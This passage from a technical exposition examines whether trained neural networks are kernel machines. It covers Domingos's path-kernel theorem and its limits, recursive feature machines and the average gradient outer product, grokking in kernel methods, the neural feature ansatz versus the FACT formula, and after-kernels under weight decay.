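Take the earlier example with one training input, x₁, whose label is 1, and another input, x. The kernel value Kₜ(x, x₁) is 0.5 until the output at x₁ reaches 0.5, and 0 after that. If Kₜ(x₁, x₁) is always 1 and training stops at t = 5, the formula gives:

| Input | Path kernel with x₁ | Coefficient of x₁ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5.000 | 0.199 | 0.993 |
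| x | 0.347 | 0.721 | 0.250 |

A kernel method would have to use the same coefficient in both rows. With 0.199, it would predict about 0.07 at x instead of 0.25.

The formula can even fail. Suppose Kₜ(x, x₁) is 1 until the output at x₁ reaches 0.5, and then −1 for an equally long time. The path kernel is then zero. The output at x rises to 0.5 but falls back only to 0.25, because the error is smaller in the second period. The formula multiplies the path kernel by a coefficient, so it can't give 0.25 whatever the coefficient is.

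Domingos acknowledges in a remark that the coefficients depend on x, but says they play a role similar to that of the example weights in a support vector machine. Those weights don't depend on x, and the difference matters because coefficients that do can produce any function. For any function f and any kernel that is never zero, setting a(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) gives f(x) = a(x)K(x, x₁). The theorem's content is therefore all in the particular integral that defines the coefficients.

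Courtois and colleagues prefer to stop before the division. They point out that the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine, since at any moment the coefficients are the same for every x. The trained network is the sum of many such machines, each with a different kernel.

They also derived a version for finite step sizes, with an error of at most a constant times the sum of the squared learning rates. In their experiments, with 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, this sum is 1, so the bound alone does not guarantee a close match.

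### An exact version for classifiers

In 2023, *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* removed both the error and the dependence on x for one class of models. In each training step, the weights jump from one point to another. If we imagine them moving along the straight line between the two points, the change in the output at x is exactly

−η Σᵢ sᵢ⟨g(x), ∇f(xᵢ)⟩,

where η is the learning rate, g(x) is the average of ∇f(x) along the line, and ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient at the start of the step. This score treats x and xᵢ differently, so it is not symmetric. The paper restores symmetry by marking each input as a training point or not and applying the matching rule to each. As a result, the kernel can give a different value for a new input that happens to be identical to a training input.

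Merging all the steps into one kernel requires the slopes sᵢ to stay constant throughout training, which they don't for squared loss. For classification, the paper counts the softmax and its logarithm as part of the network, so the loss on an example is minus the output for the right class, and its slope is always −1. The network must also start with the same output for every input, and setting the last layer's weights to zero ensures this.

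On a small artificial problem, the formula reproduced a network's outputs to machine precision. On handwritten digits, it matched well only if the average gradient g(x) was computed from many points within each step.

This is a genuine kernel machine, with coefficients that do not depend on x. But because the slopes are constant, each coefficient encodes only its example's class. Ordinary kernel regression starts with a kernel and learns the coefficients, whereas here the kernel contains everything the network learned.

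In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) extended Domingos's formula to training with small random batches, momentum, and the adaptive optimisers RMSprop and Adam. They proved that the network's output, averaged over the random choice of batches, keeps the path-kernel form up to an error proportional to the learning rate. With momentum, each gradient also affects later updates, with exponentially decreasing strength. RMSprop and Adam change the inner product so that weights with large past gradients count for less. The proofs require smooth networks, so they cover ReLU networks only while no neuron switches on or off.

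### What the theorem says about learned features

Domingos's theorem supports a loose version of claim 4, that any network trained by gradient descent can be written as a weighted sum of kernel values. It does not support claim 3, that a fixed kernel can efficiently learn whatever a network can. With different labels, the weights would take a different path and produce a different path kernel, so the counting argument doesn't apply. A network that learns biased parities has a path kernel too, even though no fixed kernel can learn them efficiently.

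Domingos nevertheless concludes that the theorem "casts doubt on the common view" that deep learning discovers new representations. He argues that deep learning, like other kernel methods, relies on predefined features (the gradients of a predefined function), and that gradient descent only selects among them.

Only the formula for the gradient is predefined. The gradient's value depends on the weights as well as the input. For a ReLU neuron with weights w and output weight a, the gradient with respect to w is ax where the neuron is active and zero elsewhere. As training changes the direction of w, the neuron becomes active on different inputs, so the feature changes. Most researchers would call this feature learning, even if it can also be described as using the labels to select features from the space of all possible ones. Guo and colleagues repeat the description of gradient descent as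 selecting features from a fixed space, but they also say that the effective kernel changes during training and comes to depend on the data.

### Do networks just memorise and compare?

Domingos also concludes from the theorem that a trained network memorises its training examples and compares new inputs with them, as a kernel machine does. This would explain why networks often fail on inputs far from their training data.

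A sum over stored examples can still express a general rule. Suppose the model f(x) = wx starts from w = 0 and is trained to fit one example, x = 1 with label 2. Its tangent kernel, K(x, x') = xx', never changes, so the trained model is exactly a kernel machine with one stored example: f(x) = 2K(x, 1). At x = 100 it predicts 200, which is right if the true function is 2x. Whether a kernel machine predicts well far from its training data depends on the kernel.

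Courtois and colleagues tested the conclusion on a task with a known rule, filling in a shape from its outline. In one dimension, the input is a row of 128 zeros and ones, and a position is inside the shape if the number of ones up to that point is odd. They designed a convolutional network that could apply this rule exactly with the right weights, and trained it on 10,000 of the more than 10¹⁴ possible rows with ten ones. When the network was wide enough, it learned the rule. Its error was about 10⁻⁷ on 100,000 rows with twenty ones instead of ten.

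The network stopped finding the rule after a small change to its design, such as a larger filter in one layer. In two dimensions, a standard image network trained on 10,000 shapes filled in new ones almost perfectly, but on a much more intricate shape its answer overlapped the right one by only 51%.

Courtois and colleagues side with Domingos, concluding that networks learn only by similarity and that nothing guarantees they will extrapolate. Their experiments support the conclusion about guarantees, but not the idea that the theorem explains why networks fail to extrapolate. In a simpler task, the input was a row of 64 positions with two ones, and the network had to say whether the middle position was inside. After training on 1,024 examples by plain gradient descent, it was right on all 2,016 possible rows. When the rows had more than two ones, a network trained the same way was no longer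 accurate outside the training set. The theorem applies to both cases, so it can't explain why the network found the rule in only one of them.

Inputs that these kernels treat as similar can also be far apart in the ordinary sense. In the small artificial problem from *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, kernel values rose and estimated uncertainty fell with distance from the training data in most directions. This is a real weakness of such networks, and the opposite of what we would expect if they compared each input with its nearest neighbours.

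### A kernel method that learns features

Domingos's kernel requires a trained network. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) introduces the recursive feature machine, which learns a kernel from the data without a network. It fits a kernel predictor, measures which input directions affect the predictions, and gives those directions more weight in the next fit.

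The measurement uses the average gradient outer product (AGOP),

G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input's coordinates, not the network's weights. For any direction u of length 1, uᵀGu is the average squared slope of f along u. The kernel contains a matrix M that determines how much each direction counts, for example

K(x, x') = exp(−γ‖x − x'‖_M), where ‖z‖²_M = zᵀMz.

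The algorithm is:

1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix, which gives an ordinary Laplace kernel.
2. Fit kernel regression with the current kernel.
3. Compute G for the resulting predictor and replace M with G, or with a power of G such as its square root.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the same training data.

For example, suppose the target depends only on the first of two coordinates, and an imperfect first fit has an average squared slope of 0.81 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. If G has no off-diagonal entries, two inputs that differ by 1 in the first coordinate are now 0.9 apart, and two that differ by 1 in the second are 0.1 apart. The next fit can therefore combine examples with very different second coordinates, so it has more data for learning how the target depends on the first.

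The first predictor can be poor as long as it varies in the right directions. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves this for targets that depend on only a few directions. The first predictor mainly captures the target's low-degree part, but its AGOP already identifies the relevant directions.

In the 2026 paper *FACT*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues ran recursive feature machines on parities of k unknown bits out of 50. The last column of the table shows the counting argument applied to their set-up.

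| Relevant bits | Possible parities | Training examples | Most that a fixed kernel can capture on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 500 | 41% |
| 3 | 19,600 | 5,000 | 26% |
| 4 | 230,300 | 50,000 | 22% |

The machines learned the task in all three cases, and their matrices M concentrated on the relevant bits. A kernel method that uses the labels to change its kernel can therefore exceed the limit for fixed kernels. The experiment does not show that plain parities are now easy to learn, because the number of training examples increased tenfold with each extra bit.

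### How much it helps on ordinary data

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared their method with others on 121 classification tasks, nearly all of them tables of measurements.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.4% |
| Laplace kernel | 83.8% |
| NTK | 82.7% |
| Random forest | 82.0% |
| Gaussian kernel | 81.8% |
| Neural network | 79.4% |

The Laplace kernel is the same method without feature learning, so feature learning added 1.6 points. The gain tended to be larger on larger datasets. Fixed kernels already outperformed networks on this benchmark, so the results do little to explain why networks do well elsewhere. The recursive feature machines took 40 minutes to train on all the tasks, while the networks took 5 hours.

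Other experiments showed similarities between the learned features. For 12 classification tasks on photographs of faces, the top eigenvector of M had a correlation above 0.99 with the corresponding eigenvector for a fully connected network's first layer.

The comparison applies only to the first layer because M reweights directions in the input but does not build features out of other features, as the later layers of a network can. Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave open the question of when those deeper features help.

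*xRFM* (2025) adapts recursive feature machines to tabular data and describes the reweighting as a form of "supervised" principal component analysis. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear version. It shows that with n examples of d-dimensional inputs, the feature matrix stays within about √(d/n) of its infinite-data counterpart at every iteration. Boix-Adsera and colleagues cite work that uses recursive feature machines to monitor other models. The method still performs worse than neural networks on some tasks, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modification to close a gap on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

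### Grokking without a network

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) applied recursive feature machines to arithmetic modulo 61, using the kernel (xᵀMx')². Every iteration fitted the training examples exactly, so the training loss was always zero. For about the first eight iterations, test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss barely changed. Accuracy then rose sharply to 100%. Grokking thus occurred without a neural network or gradient descent.

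The first iteration is kernel regression with a fixed kernel. Later iterations use the same data and fitting procedure and change only M, so the improvement from near zero to 100% comes entirely from the change in the kernel. The same conclusion is hard to establish for a network because its features and predictor change together.

The matrix M has 122 rows and columns, 61 for each of the two numbers. In the final matrix for addition or subtraction, the entry linking a first number a to a second number b depends only on their sum or only on their difference, modulo 61. M therefore reflects the order of the numbers, which the input encoding left out. This pattern developed gradually over the iterations in which test accuracy and loss did not improve.

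To check that the pattern was sufficient, Mallinar and colleagues filled a matrix with random numbers arranged in that pattern and used it to transform the inputs. An ordinary Gaussian kernel then learned addition, and did better than the recursive feature machine that had to find the pattern itself. For multiplication, the pattern appears only if the numbers being multiplied are reordered by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

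A network with one hidden layer learned the same pattern. Mallinar and colleagues compared WᵀW, where W is the network's first-layer weight matrix, with the square root of the network's AGOP, and found correlations between 0.92 and 0.96 for the four arithmetic operations.

### The neural feature ansatz and its correction

Radhakrishnan and colleagues had proposed that this correspondence holds in general. Their neural feature ansatz states that in every layer of a trained network, WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP taken with respect to that layer's input. In later versions, WᵀW may instead be proportional to a power of the AGOP, usually the square root. Since WᵀW measures how much the layer stretches each direction of its input, the ansatz means that a layer most strongly amplifies the directions that most affect the network's output. If the ansatz is right, recursive feature machines learn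 features in much the way networks do.

On the 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. The AGOP could also show what a network relied on. One network detected lipstick in photographs of faces with about 91% accuracy, but its AGOP highlighted the eyes. Accuracy fell by less than 4 points when the experimenters replaced the lips in every test image with one person's lips, and by 27 points when they replaced the eyes.

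The proofs cover only special cases. In the simplest, there is one training example x₁ and the layer's weights start at zero. Every gradient step adds a multiple of x₁ to each row of W, so the output depends only on the component of the layer's input along x₁. Both matrices are therefore multiples of x₁x₁ᵀ.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the ansatz with a formula that they could prove. Suppose training uses weight decay of strength λ and has stopped at a point where the gradient is zero. For the weights W of any layer, the pull of weight decay then exactly cancels the pull of the data. Multiplying this condition by Wᵀ gives

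WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∇ℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ,

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ. They call this the Features at Convergence Theorem, or FACT. In a network trained on all the MNIST digits, the right-hand side had a correlation of 0.999 with the first layer's WᵀW, compared with 0.909 for the square root of the AGOP. On CIFAR-10, the correlations were 0.896 and 0.722. FACT's would be exactly 1 if training had fully converged.

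They also constructed a case in which the ansatz fails. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and nearly every input is the point (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the target has slope 0.02 along x₁ and x₂ and slope zero along x₃ and x₄, so the AGOP is concentrated on the first two coordinates. But the network also has to fit the rare other inputs, and most of its weight goes to fitting the larger term, x₃x₄. The AGOP's cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068, while FACT's was 0.994.

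The failure required an extreme input distribution, and the two formulas usually agree. Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP with FACT in recursive feature machines and got 85.2% accuracy on 120 of the tabular datasets, compared with 85.1% with the AGOP and 83.7% without feature learning. The FACT version also grokked modular addition. But FACT describes only the end of training, and its correlation with WᵀW was low for most of the training run.

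### A kernel formula for networks that learn features

Weight decay also makes it possible to write a trained network as a real kernel method, without coefficients that depend on x. Let the loss be half the average squared error plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², and suppose that training has reached a point where its gradient is zero. Then

λθ = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))∇f(xᵢ),

where ∇ is again the gradient with respect to the weights θ. In a ReLU network with k layers of weights and no biases, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by cᵏ. For any function that scales in this way, the inner product of θ and ∇f(x) equals kf(x). Taking the inner product of both sides with ∇f(x) therefore gives

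f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), with αᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/(nkλ),

where K is the after-kernel, the tangent kernel at the end of training. These are exactly the coefficients of kernel regression with the after-kernel and a ridge penalty of strength kλ. The match is exact because weight decay gradually erases the traces that earlier kernels left in the output.

The smallest example is f(x) = awx, with one training input equal to 1, λ = 0.1 and equal positive starting values for a and w. With label 1, training ends at an output of 0.9 and an after-kernel value of 1.8. Kernel regression with this kernel and a ridge penalty of 0.2 gives 1.8/(1.8 + 0.2), which is also 0.9. With label 10, the output is 9.9 and the kernel value is 19.8. Regression with the kernel fixed at 1.8 would predict only 9, because a fixed kernel's predictions are proportional to the labels. The network's output is closer to 10 because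 its kernel grows with the label.

The same is true of infinitely wide networks that learn features. If the linear network in the mean-field scaling learns the first coordinate from unlimited data with weight decay 0.1, its final kernel value for inputs of length 1 is 1.8 along that coordinate and 0.9 along the others. If the target were the second coordinate, the larger value would be along that one instead.

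In nonlinear networks, theorists have to solve for the kernel and the predictions together. The errors determine how the neurons change, the distribution of neurons determines the kernel, and the kernel determines how the errors shrink. When the network is infinitely wide, the randomness of the individual neurons averages out, so the data, the labels and the training procedure fully determine the kernel at each moment.

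Kernel regression and feature learning are therefore compatible if the kernel can depend on the labels. The terminology already reflects this, since *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) classifies recursive feature machines as kernel machines while noting that other kernel machines do not learn features.

Most of the benefits of a reduction, however, require a fixed kernel. The formulas that predict test error take the kernel's eigenvalues as given, but here training determines them. Recursive feature machines avoid training a network, and each fit is a convex problem with a closed-form solution. But they too have to learn the kernel from the labels, and they learn only the features that come from reweighting the input.
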